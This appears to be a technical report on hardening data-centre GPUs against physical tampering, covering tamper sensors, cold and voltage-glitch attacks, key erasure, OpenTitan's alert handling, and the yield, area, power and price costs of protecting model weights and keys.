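Clearing a register can leak information too, through the current it draws. If all 256 bits of a random key reset to 0 together, an attacker who measured the total current perfectly would learn how many had been 1. That count gives the attacker about 5 bits of information on average, so the key is still far too hard to guess. The leak is worse if the attacker can measure small groups of bits separately. The revised design uses complementary registers, which store each bit beside its opposite. Resetting a pair to 0 always flips exactly one of its two bits, whatever the key.

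The sensor could respond much sooner on a GPU because the clock is faster. The delay through the sensor's chain of gates has to be longer than half a clock cycle, or the sensor would raise alarms during normal operation. Half a cycle is 50 nanoseconds at 10 megahertz, the speed of one of the test circuits, and 0.25 nanoseconds at 2 gigahertz. However, GPUs stop the clocks in idle blocks to save power, so the sensor would need to monitor a clock that always runs while a key is loaded.

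### Cooling the sensor

The improved sensor also failed in the cold. In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) added it to an FPGA version of OpenTitan, along with an alarm that would erase the key if the chip got colder than −40 °C. At room temperature, the sensor detected a fast voltage drop and cleared the AES key. When they repeated the test at −36 °C, just above the alarm's threshold, the sensor did not respond, and the key was still in its registers when the chip woke up.

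The cold slowed the chip's gates, as it does in many modern manufacturing processes, so the signal took longer to pass down the sensor's chain. The voltage drop then stopped the chip before the sensor could raise the alarm. The temperature alarm did not go off because −36 °C was within its permitted range.

Much lower temperatures disabled sensors without any deliberate voltage change. On a 16-nanometre AMD chip, an internal clock stopped at about −100 °C. The temperature and voltage readings stayed at their last values while the chip kept cooling, so software would have read nothing abnormal. On an older AMD chip, a generated clock stopped, but the status signal that should have reported the failure did not change.

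Dana and colleagues countered the milder attack by heating the sensor. They surrounded it with 1,500 ring oscillators that switch on when the die gets too cold. These warmed the die from −29 °C to about −22.5 °C, enough for the sensor to work again and erase the key. The FPGA core's power rose from about 30 to 323 milliwatts, but only while the heaters were on.

The problem should be easier to solve on a data-centre GPU. An FPGA may have to work in a drone or in the Arctic, so its designer cannot treat −36 °C as an attack. A GPU doesn't need to run confidential jobs below about 10 °C, so its root of trust could load keys only when the die was warmer than that, and clear them if it cooled again. A GPU that arrived cold would warm itself up first. The designer would still have to test the sensor at high temperatures, because some chips get faster as they cool, and an attacker might try heating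 those instead. Dana and colleagues found that the Microchip device behaved this way, at least down to about −125 °C.

### How long a GPU's supply would last

The capacitors in and around a GPU package store some charge, which keeps the voltage up briefly if the supply fails. For a constant current, the time the voltage takes to fall is:

t = C × ΔV / I

A capacitance *C* can supply a current *I* for a time *t* = *C*Δ*V*/*I* before its voltage falls by Δ*V*. With 1 millifarad, a fall of 0.3 volts and a current of 1,000 amperes, *t* is 0.3 microseconds. Overwriting the H100's memory would take about 90,000 times as long.

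| Charge available | Current | Time to fall by 0.3 V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 µF on the die alone | 1,000 A | 0.6 ns |
| 1 mF in and around the package | 1,000 A | 0.3 µs |
| 1 mF in and around the package | 100 A | 3 µs |
| 1 nF reserved for the erasing circuit | 1 mA | 0.3 µs |

In practice, the current falls with the voltage and drops sharply once the clocks stop, so the chip has longer than it would at constant current. The GPU could gain more time by stopping its arithmetic units as soon as it detects a problem. But an attacker can also drain charge from the supply or remove capacitors from the board, and the wiring limits how quickly distant capacitors can deliver their charge. If only the charge on the die is certain to be available, a GPU at full load has 0.6 nanoseconds, or about one clock cycle.

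The erasing circuit therefore needs its own energy store and must work without a clock. A 1-nanofarad capacitor would take up less than 0.1 mm² of the die at typical densities. If the erasing circuit drew 1 milliampere, the capacitor would run it for 0.3 microseconds, which is more than enough for a register that clears in a nanosecond. A one-way switch between the capacitor and the main supply would stop the charge from draining into the rest of the GPU.

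The alarm also has to reach the erasing circuit while the sensors are losing power. A designer could reverse the usual arrangement, so that each sensor sends a continuous signal until it detects tampering, and the register clears when any signal stops. A sensor that lost power would then trigger erasure of the key, but so would a single broken sensor.

### Registers that lose their contents when the voltage falls

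Another approach builds the sensor and the erasing circuit into the register itself, so no alarm signal has to travel between them. Roy and Forte, in *MUX-based Polymorphic Registers and FSMs to Protect Roots of Trust*, designed registers around a gate whose behaviour depends on the supply voltage. The gate passes its input through unchanged at normal voltage, but always outputs 0 below a threshold that the designer sets by choosing the transistor sizes. When the voltage falls, gates placed at certain points in a register force the stored bit to 0, to 1 or to a random value.

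In simulations of a 45-nanometre process, the results were:

| | Ordinary register | Forced to 0 | Forced to 1 | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time at room temperature | None | 1.1 ns | 0.75 ns | 13 ns |
| Area per register | 12 µm² | 26.4 µm² | 26.4 µm² | 43 µm² |
| Average power per register | 0.8 µW | 25 µW | 12.6 µW | 52.2 µW |
| Extra area in an AES core | – | 6.24% | 6.24% | 13.5% |
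| Power of the AES core, compared with the original | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

An earlier self-erasing latch took 84 nanoseconds to respond. The new registers are much faster, but nobody has yet reported making them in silicon.

The extra power is acceptable for a key, since a 256-bit register of the forced-to-0 type would use 6.4 milliwatts. Storing the H100's 50-megabyte cache in the same way would take more than 400 million one-bit registers and about 10 kilowatts, so this method cannot protect the weights while the GPU is computing with them.

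The threshold would be hard to set on a GPU's main supply. Like a glitch detector's trip point, it has to lie between the deepest normal droop and the voltage at which the logic stops. In the simulations, every register kept its data at 10% below the normal voltage, and the forced types always lost their data at 50% below. The 28% droop measured on a GPU lies between those two points. A key store with its own regulated supply would have smaller droops, which would leave more room for the threshold.

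These registers lose the key only when the voltage is low. An attacker who stopped the clock another way, such as with extreme cold, could leave the voltage high enough to preserve the key, so the registers would work best alongside a clock-stop sensor.

### Keys that exist when the GPU is off

None of these circuits protects the identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses. The key is still there when the GPU has no power, and an attacker can work on it for months without setting off a sensor.

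HSMs solve this by keeping their keys in a small battery-backed memory, which the sensors can clear at any time. A typical coin cell stores about 0.7 watt-hours, enough to supply 13 microwatts for six years. That could power a few hundred bits of memory and some very simple sensors. At their simulated power, 256 of Roy and Forte's forced-to-0 registers would empty the cell in less than five days. A flat battery would erase the GPU's identity, so the manufacturer would need a secure way to issue a new identity.

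A PUF rebuilds the key at each start, so it needs no battery and leaves no stored key to read when the power is off. But while the GPU is using the key, the key sits in registers like any other, and an attacker can restart the GPU as often as needed to bring it back. Petrie and Aarne warn that rebuilding a key may take seconds. Tampering that damages the PUF would therefore prevent the next start-up, but the damage would not stop an attack on a key already in use.

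Microchip's response to Chypnosis relies partly on a PUF, which supplies the keys that decrypt its FPGAs' configurations. Microchip considers extraction of these keys during programming extremely unlikely because programming is rare and usually happens in a trusted place. This argument is weaker for a GPU, which uses its keys at every start and throughout a confidential job, often in a building that the customer does not control.

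### Destroying the chip

A GPU could also destroy itself when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne write that deleting the data and keys is enough to keep data confidential. They reserve permanent destruction for hardware that enforces limits on its own future use, because the owner might be willing to lose the keys to remove those limits.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the chip. The first uses antifuses, one-time memory cells that start disconnected and connect permanently when the chip applies a high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them across the die so that setting them makes the chip unusable, but they would have to be part of the original design. Large capacitors that discharge into critical circuits would be simpler and need no change to the die. A layer of reactive material could also burn out parts of the chip, but they call this more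 experimental.

A chip that no longer works may still contain readable secrets. For example, a voltage surge could ruin the processor but leave the pattern of its fuses intact. Antifuses may also be slow to set. If each took 10 microseconds and the chip could set only one at a time, a thousand would take 10 milliseconds. The GPU should therefore clear its keys electrically before it starts to destroy any hardware.

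*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization. The project tested small commercial explosives on NVIDIA P100 GPUs, with licensed staff and permits. Of the eight tests listed, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had little clear effect. The talk calls the method reliable when the explosive is positioned correctly, but three failures in eight tests are too many for a last line of defence.

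Pulverising the die with an explosive charge would destroy a fused identity key, which electrical clearing cannot do. But it would not have stopped the attacks described above, which prevented either the alarm or the response to it. Like an erasing circuit, a charge needs a working sensor and trigger, and the listed results include no test of a tamper sensor setting off a charge.

Accidental destruction would also be expensive. If each GPU had one false trigger every 1,000 years on average, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 100 a year, worth $12.6 million at the rack-share price. An insider who learned how to set off the sensors could deliberately destroy a whole rack. With explosives, a false trigger could also injure a technician. The BSides talk lists permits, staff training, shipping approval and safe disposal among the requirements, and leaves a certified container for future work.

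The talk also suggests protecting GPUs this way during shipping, starting at the factory. The sensors would then have to run on a battery for weeks and tolerate vibration, rough handling and a −40 °C aircraft hold, with a live charge next to the chip.

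## What would these measures cost in yield, area, power and speed?

Spreading a mesh, laser monitoring and glitch detectors across both dies of a Rubin GPU would cost roughly 6–9% of the GPU's $126,000 share of the rack price. Protecting only a 2 mm² key-holding block on each die would cost less than 1%. Wasted silicon accounts for little of either figure. The two dies cost about $1,100 to make, so losing 1% of them costs about $11 per GPU, whereas a GPU that runs 1% slower costs its buyer about $1,260 in lost computing.

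### How defects reduce yield

A killer defect is a particle or printing error that stops the circuit it lands on from working. If killer defects land independently and at random, the share of dies without any is:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Here *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of killer defects per unit of area. An 8 cm² die at 0.1 killer defects per cm² has 0.8 on average, so 45% of dies have none. On the same process, 99.6% of 4 mm² card chips would have none.

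Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the other dies clean. The negative binomial model allows for this:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A lower α means that defects cluster more. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers this model because it accounts for clustering. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses values of α between 1 and 8 for older processes, and *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives 10 for a 7-nanometre process. For the GPU die, α = 10 gives a yield of 46%, α = 2 gives 51% and α = 1 gives 56%. The choice of model therefore matters for a large die with strong clustering, but not for a 2 mm² block, where every version gives 99.8%.

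TSMC's most recent absolute figures for defect density are several years old. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reported 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for the 5-nanometre process, and TSMC expected the figure to fall below 0.10 within months. Blackwell's process belongs to the same family. Rubin uses the 3-nanometre family, for which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a 2025 chart that compares processes without giving absolute values. A density of 0.1 defects per cm² for Rubin is therefore an estimate.

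*CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a cost model for multi-die chips, uses much more pessimistic assumptions: 0.5 defects per cm² at 3 nanometres, 70% of which land where they cause a fault. At that density, only 6% of GPU dies would be perfect.

### Why a broken mesh is harder to rescue than a broken core

GPU makers sell many imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), published by Cerebras, a maker of wafer-sized AI chips, explains that the H100 has 144 streaming multiprocessors but NVIDIA sells it with 132 active. NVIDIA can therefore sell a die with up to 12 faulty ones. Caches, memory controllers and internal links may take up as much as half the die, and designers can build spares into those too.

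Suppose the multiprocessors fill half of an 8 cm² die and the other half has no spares. The maker can switch off nearly every defective multiprocessor, so only defects in the other half matter. At 0.1 defects per cm², exp(−0.4) = 67% of dies are sellable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates 40–70% for Blackwell's dies, with 60% most likely. The same calculation with Graening and colleagues' defect density gives only 25%, so 0.1 looks closer to the truth.

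A mesh has no spare capacity of this kind. If the maker switches off a broken section, the die still computes correctly, but an attacker can drill through the gap.

If the mesh adds 0.005 killer defects per cm², the extra loss is:

- 1 − exp(−8 × 0.005) = 3.9% of dies for a mesh over the whole die
- 1 − exp(−0.02 × 0.005) = 0.01% of dies for a mesh over 2 mm²

The figure of 0.005 is a guess, reached by dividing the 0.1 defects evenly among 20 layers. The real figure is probably lower, because mesh wires half a micrometre wide are much harder to break than the fine wiring near the transistors. The calculation does not depend on Rubin's defect density, because the mesh removes the same share of dies whatever the starting yield.

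Spare lines could rescue most of the broken meshes. The tester finds the broken line and blows fuses that switch the sender and receiver to a spare. But the spare runs somewhere else, so the broken line still leaves a gap. With lines 1 µm apart, the widest hole an attacker could drill undetected would grow from almost 1.5 µm to almost 2.5 µm. A second mesh layer at right angles would limit this weakness, since its lines would still cross the gap every micrometre.

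The designer could also divide the mesh into sections that match the multiprocessors. When a section breaks, the maker switches off both the section and the multiprocessor beneath it. The gap then exposes nothing useful, as long as no other sensitive wires run there. If multiprocessors fill half the die, this would cut the loss from 4% to about 2%. A mesh covering only 2 mm² breaks so rarely that neither technique is worth using.

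### What a lost die costs

The dollar figures from here on are estimates. Epoch AI puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, and Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported in June 2026 that TSMC was raising prices by around 5–10%. A wafer holds 64 dies of 800 mm² by Du and colleagues' formula. At $21,000 a wafer and a 60% yield, a good die costs about $550 and a pair about $1,100.

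The same method gives about $890 for the two dies in a B200, a Blackwell GPU. That agrees with Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which puts the dies at less than 15% of the total.

Losing 3.9% of dies to broken meshes would therefore add about $45 to the cost of a Rubin GPU. If the mesh covered only a 2 mm² block on each die, these losses would add 11 cents.

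The loss would be more serious while wafers are scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, all the main families of AI chip are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre processes in 2026. If wafers limit how many GPUs NVIDIA can make, each lost pair of dies is also a lost sale. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI rack may cost $7.8 million* estimates $55,000 per GPU, excluding its share of the rack, so losing 4% of sales would cost NVIDIA about $2,200 in revenue for each GPU it did sell. The totals below exclude this lost revenue because it depends on the shortage.

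### Testing before packaging

If a maker assembled two untested dies that each had a 60% chance of working, 36% of packages would work. Makers therefore test each die while it is still on the wafer. In an example from Graening and colleagues with 16 dies per package, a test that caught 95% of faults was the cheapest option. A test that caught only half was the most expensive because so many good dies ended up in failed packages.

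An active mesh is easy to test at this stage because the mesh's own comparison detects a broken line within microseconds. Finding the break after assembly would be expensive. A B200 contains about $2,900 of memory and $1,100 of packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that the maker cannot recover the dies or memory from a failed package. If the maker found broken meshes only then, 7.7% of packages would fail, adding about $400 to the cost of each good GPU at B200 prices. Rubin's newer memory would increase the added cost.

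Some defences, such as a mesh in the interposer or a circuit that checks for the cooler, cannot be tested on the wafer because they exist only once the chip is packaged. Design & Reuse reports that TSMC now achieves packaging yields above 98% on its largest packages of this type. Each extra percentage point of yield lost to faulty tamper sensors would cost about $50 at B200 prices.

### Calibrating sensors

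Graening and colleagues work out the cost of testing by multiplying the test time by the machine's cost per second. The calculations below assume 10 cents a second.

If each laser sensor covers a radius of 100 µm, a package needs 62,000 of them, or 31,000 per die. At 1 millisecond per sensor, calibrating one die takes 31 seconds. Sensors that respond to temperature need calibration at several temperatures, and the die takes time to settle at each one. With three temperatures and a minute to settle at each, calibration costs about $27 per die, or $55 per GPU.

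A 2 mm² block would need only about 77 such sensors, which the tester could calibrate in less than a tenth of a second. But having fewer sensors wouldn't shorten the time the die takes to settle at each temperature, so the cost would still be around $36 per GPU. The maker could avoid most of that cost by calibrating the sensors during tests that already run at those temperatures.

Some sensors will be too sensitive to calibrate. If one in a million is unusable, the maker loses the 3% of dies that have at least one, which adds $34 to the cost of each GPU. If one in 100,000 is unusable, the maker loses 27% of dies, which adds about $400. If only a small block is protected, with 77 sensors, the same failure rates would lose 0.008% and 0.08% of dies. The maker could switch off a bad sensor if its neighbours covered the same area, but that would require more sensors.

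### Lost speed and extra power

NVIDIA already makes its dies as large as the lithography machine allows, so a defence that needs more area has to replace something else on the die. Silicon costs about 70 cents per mm² to make, but if the defence displaces computing circuits and speed falls in proportion, each mm² it takes up costs the buyer about $79.

That makes laser monitoring the most expensive defence a maker might realistically spread across the whole GPU. Alioto and colleagues' leakage monitor, which added 4.35% to the area of their test chip, would displace about $5,500 of computing. It would also reduce speed by something on the order of a percentage point, costing another $1,260. Small, widely spaced sensors would take up about 0.4% of the silicon and cost around $500, but nobody has shown that they would work equally well on a GPU.

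The mesh can slow the chip by taking metal from the power grid. Suppose it takes a fifth of the power metal from a layer that contributes 8 microohms to each die's supply path. The layer's resistance rises by 2 microohms, which lowers the voltage by 2 millivolts at 1,000 amperes. If the maker did nothing, the gates would be about 0.4% slower, a loss of $470. Raising the supply by 2 millivolts would restore the speed but use an extra 4 watts per package.

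Over six years, 4 watts costs about $17 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a site with no spare power, the operator has to run slightly fewer GPUs, so 4 watts out of 1,800 is equivalent to losing about $280 of computing. By the same reasoning, a mesh that switches fast enough to use 29 watts would cost between $120 and $2,000, which is a good reason to run it slowly.

If interference from the mesh also forced the designer to lower the clock speed by 1%, that would cost another $1,260, though a slow mesh might avoid this loss.

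### Masks, design work and delay

Each extra wiring layer adds processing steps and at least one mask, the patterned plate used to print the layer. If an extra layer raised the wafer price by 2%, it would add $22 per GPU. Even $2 million of extra masks would add less than 50 cents per GPU if spread across NVIDIA's Blackwell shipments, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.5 to 5 million units.

Design work is a larger expense. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company's spending on its modern GPU architectures and designs exceeds $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. If tamper protection added 1% to that, it would cost $100 million, or about $21 per GPU. But if NVIDIA sold the protection only in a special version and made 10,000 of them, the same work would cost $10,000 per GPU. Including the protection in every GPU would be much cheaper,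 even though most buyers would not need it.

Delaying a GPU's release could cost more than everything else. If NVIDIA sold 4.8 million Rubin GPUs over two years at $55,000 each, a one-month delay would postpone about $11 billion of sales. Customers would buy some older GPUs in the meantime, so the actual loss would be smaller. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading AI chip designs might take one to four years. A GPU maker would probably drop a defence that was not ready in time rather than delay the product.

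### Returns and false alarms

Tamper protection also makes it harder for the maker to find out why a GPU failed. The maker's engineers use the same laser microscopes and probes as an attacker, so the GPU may lock itself or erase its keys when they examine it. The maker could build in a way to turn off the protection on returned GPUs, but attackers would try to use it too. If the maker replaced one GPU in 1,000 because of an unexplained alarm, the cost would average $55 per GPU sold.

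False alarms in the data centre could cost more. $126,000 over six years is about $2.40 per GPU-hour, so if a false alarm triggers a reset and a 10,000-GPU job loses ten minutes, that wastes $4,000 of computing. One false alarm per GPU every ten years would cost $2,400 over the GPU's life, compared with $24 at one every 1,000 years.

A false alarm that permanently disables the GPU costs at least $55,000, the price of a replacement. Even at one false alarm every 1,000 years, the average cost would be $330 per GPU. The totals below assume that a false alarm only resets the GPU, or that the maker can issue new keys if the alarm erases the old ones.

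### All the measures compared

The table gives the overhead of each measure as a share of the whole GPU unless noted. "Both dies" means full coverage, and "blocks" means one 2 mm² block on each die, drawing 0.1 watts. The letter after each figure shows how far to trust it. M means the figure is scaled from researchers' measurements on a chip, C means it was calculated or simulated, and G means it is a guess. Even the M figures come from much smaller and usually older chips.

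| Measure | Coverage | Extra area | Extra power | Speed lost | Dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mesh, one layer | Both dies | Up to 0.1% (C) | 0.2–1.8% (C) | 0–1% (G) | 4% (G) |
| | Blocks | Under 0.01% (C) | Under 0.01% (C) | None (C) | 0.01% (G) |
| Ordinary wiring as a shield | Both dies | Not practical | – | – | – |
| | Blocks | Under 0.01% (C) | Under 0.01% (C) | Under 1%, blocks only (C) | Under 0.01% (G) |
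| Leakage monitoring for lasers | Both dies | 4.35% (M) | Almost none (M) | About 1% (M) | 3% (G) |
| | Blocks | 0.01% (M) | Almost none (M) | About 1%, blocks only (M) | 0.01% (G) |
| Copper wire in the back side | Both dies | Under 0.01% (M) | Almost none (M) | Unknown; die runs hotter | Unknown |
| | Blocks | Under 0.01% (M) | Almost none (M) | Unknown; whole die still needs thinning | Unknown |
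| Glitch detectors | Both dies, 100 sensors | 0.01% (M) | Almost none (M) | None (G) | Under 0.01% (G) |
| | Blocks, a few sensors | Under 0.01% (M) | Almost none (M) | None (G) | Under 0.01% (G) |
| Dual-rail logic | Both dies | 210% (M) | 270–1,250% at equal speed (M) | 74% (M) | Needs six dies, not two (C) |
| | Blocks | 0.5% (M) | Up to 0.2% (C) | 74%, blocks only (M) | 0.4% (C) |
| Masking | Both dies | 64% (M) | 450% (M) | Unknown | Needs more than three dies (C) |
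| | Blocks | 0.2% (M) | Under 0.1% (C) | Unknown, blocks only | 0.1% (C) |
| Self-clearing registers | 50 MB cache | Not practical | About 10 kW (C) | – | – |
| | Blocks, one key each | 0.01% (C) | Under 0.01% (C) | None (G) | 0.01% (C) |

Almost every measure adds little overhead if it covers only the blocks that need protection. The copper wire is an exception, because the manufacturer would have to thin the whole 800 mm² die even to protect 2 mm² of it.

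### Would buyers accept the cost?

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra cost would become a significant burden on AI developers at 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. On a $126,000 rack share, those thresholds are about $1,300–2,500, $6,300 and $25,000.

The next table adds up the estimated costs. The total for both dies leaves out dual-rail logic because it would make the GPU unsellable.

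| Estimated cost per GPU | Both dies | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Dies lost to broken mesh lines | $45 | $0.11 |
| Extra wiring layer | $22 | None, using existing layers |
| Weaker power grid | $17–280 | Almost none |
| Slower clock because of the mesh | $0–1,260 | None |
| Laser monitoring: area and speed | $6,700 | Up to $14 |
| Dual-rail logic: area | Left out | $6–660 |
| Dies lost to defects in the larger blocks | – | $5 |
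| Unusable sensors | $34 | $0.09 |
| Calibration | $55 | Up to $36 |
| Design work | $21 | Up to $21 |
| Returns | $55 | Up to $55 |
| Resets from false alarms | $24–2,400 | Up to $24 |
| **Total** | **About $7,000–10,900 (6–9%)** | **About $10–820 (under 1%)** |

Protecting the blocks would cost $820, which is below the lowest limit and is 1.5% of the price of even the $55,000 GPU alone. Protecting both dies would cost more than Petrie and Aarne think buyers would accept under regulation, but well under the 20% limit.

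The estimate for both dies depends mostly on laser monitoring. Using the smaller sensors that might cost $500 would reduce the total to between $800 and $4,700, or about 1–4%. Omitting laser monitoring would reduce it further but leave the exposed back side with little protection. Dual-rail logic throughout the GPU would far exceed even the 20% limit.

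## Would it be enough to harden only the part that holds the keys?

Hardening only the key-holding part of a GPU would make it much more difficult to steal the GPU's identity or load altered firmware, but it would leave the model weights exposed. The GPU has to send session keys out of that area to its encryption engines. Once an engine decrypts the weights, they spread through the memory, caches and registers, where an attacker could read them without a key.

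### A small secure chip inside a large one

Most large processors already contain a secure subsystem, a region of at most a few square millimetres with its own processor and memory. The rest of the chip can ask it to sign or decrypt something but cannot read its keys. OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, is the easiest example to study because most of its design is public. Its Earl Grey chip is a separate microcontroller, but a GPU maker could fit similar circuits into a corner of a die:

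- a processor with two identical cores that run the same program, so that a fault in one causes a mismatch
- 128 kilobytes of working memory and 32 kilobytes of fixed start-up code, both scrambled
- engines for encryption, hashing and signatures
- a key manager, which derives working keys from a stored root key
- a random number generator

OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes an analogue block that generates the chip's clocks, regulates its core voltage and contains its tamper sensors. The main clock runs at about 100 megahertz with deliberate random variation, which makes a glitch harder to time. The separate regulator would be especially useful on a GPU, because a sensor with its own quiet supply is easier to calibrate than one sharing a supply with the arithmetic units.

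Earl Grey keeps its code in flash memory, which is generally unavailable on the most advanced manufacturing processes. OpenTitan's Earl Grey 2 design replaces both flash and fuses with resistive RAM, a rewritable memory, to suit newer processes. A GPU that stored its identity key this way could erase the key after an attack, which is impossible with fuses. TSMC would first have to offer resistive RAM on the process the GPU uses.

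### Named sensors and general claims

Chip makers publish more about how these subsystems keep out hostile software than about how they resist physical attack. Gu and colleagues describe three security processors on the H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks the first firmware, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees session keys with the CPU, and SEC2 reads the identity key. Gu and colleagues also describe signature checks, access controls and memory wiping, but no voltage, clock or light sensors.

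NVIDIA's accounts differ on whether the FSP or SEC2 handles attestation. Gu and colleagues say this makes no difference to security, because the design trusts both. But it matters for tamper protection, because the hardened area has to include every processor that handles a key. On Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, which suggests that NVIDIA is moving these tasks into one processor, and that would leave less to harden.

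Apple says that its Secure Enclave, a subsystem in its phone and laptop chips, runs at a lower clock speed partly to resist clock and power attacks. It also says that the enclave's AES engine protects against power analysis. Apple lists physical tamper detection for a separate storage chip that works with the enclave, but doesn't say what the chip detects.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a shared root of trust for data-centre chips. It is a design for digital logic, including a key vault whose contents firmware can use but not read. Shields and voltage sensors depend on the manufacturing process, so each chip maker has to add its own. NVIDIA's involvement does not mean that Rubin contains Caliptra.

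OpenTitan's *Interface Signals* is more specific and lists 11 alert signals from sensors and detectors, including an active shield, clock and voltage glitch detectors, and a temperature sensor. However, OpenTitan leaves most of the sensor settings to the chip's manufacturer, Nuvoton, and does not give the levels at which the sensors trip.

| Subsystem | Documented isolation | Documented tamper sensors |
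|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 security processors | Signed firmware, fused identity key, access controls | None in the account by Gu and colleagues |
| AMD Secure Processor | Own processor and memory | None that stopped the 2021 glitch attack |
| Intel security engine | Own processor, in the chipset | Replica circuit for voltage and clock glitches |
| Apple Secure Enclave | Own processor, encrypted memory | Unspecified, in a separate storage chip |
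| Caliptra | Own processor, key vault | Left to the chip maker |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | Paired cores, scrambled memory, key manager | Active shield, clock, voltage, temperature and others |

### From alarm to erasure in OpenTitan

OpenTitan's alert handler is a circuit that responds to possible attacks even if the processor cannot. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* says designers should use alerts only for events that they expect never to happen. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the handler describes the process:

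1. A sensor signals on two wires, one normally low and one normally high. A change on either wire counts, so an attacker who blocks only one does not stop the alarm.
2. The alarm reaches the alert handler, which has 64 alert inputs. Others come from circuits such as the memories and encryption engines.
3. The handler looks up which of four classes the alert belongs to and sends the processor an interrupt.
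4. If software does not clear the interrupt in time, or if the class collects too many alerts, the hardware takes over.
5. The hardware goes through up to four timed phases. Each can trigger a different response, such as an urgent interrupt, an erasure or a reset.

In the documentation's example, the phases last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clock cycles. At 24 megahertz, the speed of Earl Grey's peripheral circuits, the first phase lasts 42 microseconds and the last 42 milliseconds. An attacker who can freeze a chip in under a microsecond would easily beat this schedule. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* describes a faster route for critical alerts, which takes at least four cycles, or six to eight if the sensor runs from a different clock, with eight cycles taking a third of a microsecond.

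Two of the four response lines lead to the life-cycle controller, the circuit that decides which functions the chip allows. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for that controller, a signal on either line puts the chip into a temporary scrap state. The key manager wipes its contents, and other circuits clear their sensitive registers. A power cycle returns the chip to normal, so a false alarm does not destroy it, but an attacker can try again.

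The alert handler tests its own wires at random times. OpenTitan's figures imply about 16 tests every 500,000 cycles, or one every 1.3 milliseconds. Half of these go to the response lines and half to the 64 alarm lines, so each alarm line is tested about six times a second on average. If the tests stop reaching a response circuit, the circuit triggers on its own, in case someone has disabled the handler.

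All of this depends on a running clock, and the guide strongly recommends a separate network for any response that must work without one. Mitard et al. and Dana et al. froze only FPGA versions of OpenTitan, so they did not test the sensors in Earl Grey.

To avoid false alarms, OpenTitan's handler ignores alerts from any circuit whose clock is off to save power. A GPU maker who copied this design would also have to make each encryption engine clear its keys before its clock turns off.

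### The path of a key through a GPU

On the H100, secrets leave the security processors at several points:

1. SEC2 reads the identity key from fuses. The key stays inside the area that a maker would harden.
2. The GSP and the driver on the CPU agree a master secret, from which both sides derive the 44 session keys. The CPU now has its own copy of every session key, outside the GPU altogether.
3. The GSP uses six of the keys and SEC2 uses another six. The other 32 go to eight copy engines, which move data between the CPU and the GPU. These keys have left the hardened area.
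4. The CPU encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer. A copy engine fetches them over PCIe, decrypts them and writes them to the high-bandwidth memory. The weights are now unencrypted and outside the hardened area.
5. The arithmetic units read the weights through the caches into their registers, which spreads them across the compute die.
6. If several GPUs share the model, they exchange data over NVLink. The H100 sends this data unencrypted. On Blackwell the hardware encrypts it, so the link circuits need keys too.

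Gu and colleagues note that each pair of GPUs needs its own keys. In a rack of 72, every GPU would have to hold keys for the other 71.

When the job ends, SEC2 can delete the session keys and wipe the memory before anyone else can use the GPU. This protects a customer from the next customer, but not from someone probing the GPU while the job runs.

The keys are also likely to move. Trusted I/O, a planned replacement for the shared buffers, encrypts the PCIe link itself, and Linux gained initial support for this encryption in February 2026. With Trusted I/O, the keys for this traffic would sit in the link interface at the edge of the die instead of in the copy engines, so the extra protection would have to move there.

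Hardening the three security processors would therefore protect the identity key, attestation, the firmware checks and any other keys that stay inside them. It would not protect the session keys in the engines, the copies on the CPU or the weights in use.

Hardening only the part that holds the keys would not fix logical leaks either. Gu and colleagues read about four million positions in the H100's control registers from the untrusted side. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not said what most of them do.

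### Protecting each encryption engine

A GPU maker could surround each copy engine with a small shield, a glitch detector and a clock-stop sensor. The route to the engine also needs protection, because a key may have to cross up to 42 mm of silicon. The security processor could send the key as two random shares along separate routes, so an attacker would have to probe both. The engine would combine the shares on arrival and keep the key in registers that clear without a clock.

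A fast AES engine can hold many more secret bits than the 256 in its key. It expands the key into 15 round keys of 128 bits each, and a fully pipelined engine stores them all. An attacker who reads any two consecutive round keys can reverse the expansion and calculate the original key, so the shield and sensors have to cover all 1,920 bits.

Encrypting the GPU's own memory would take far more engines, about 94 on the H100. If they all used the same key, an attacker could extract it from the least protected engine. Giving each engine a different key would limit the loss from breaking one to about 1% of the memory.

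Making those engines resistant to power analysis would take a lot of die area. Intel's hardened 14-nanometre engine handles 839 megabits a second in 0.0049 mm². Matching the H100's memory bandwidth would take about 28,600 copies, or 140 mm². A 3-nanometre process might shrink that to around 30 mm², or 4% of a Rubin die, but Rubin's memory is several times faster, so it would need more copies. A maker might reasonably settle for ordinary engines, because the usual power attack requires known inputs or outputs and the encrypted data never leaves the package.

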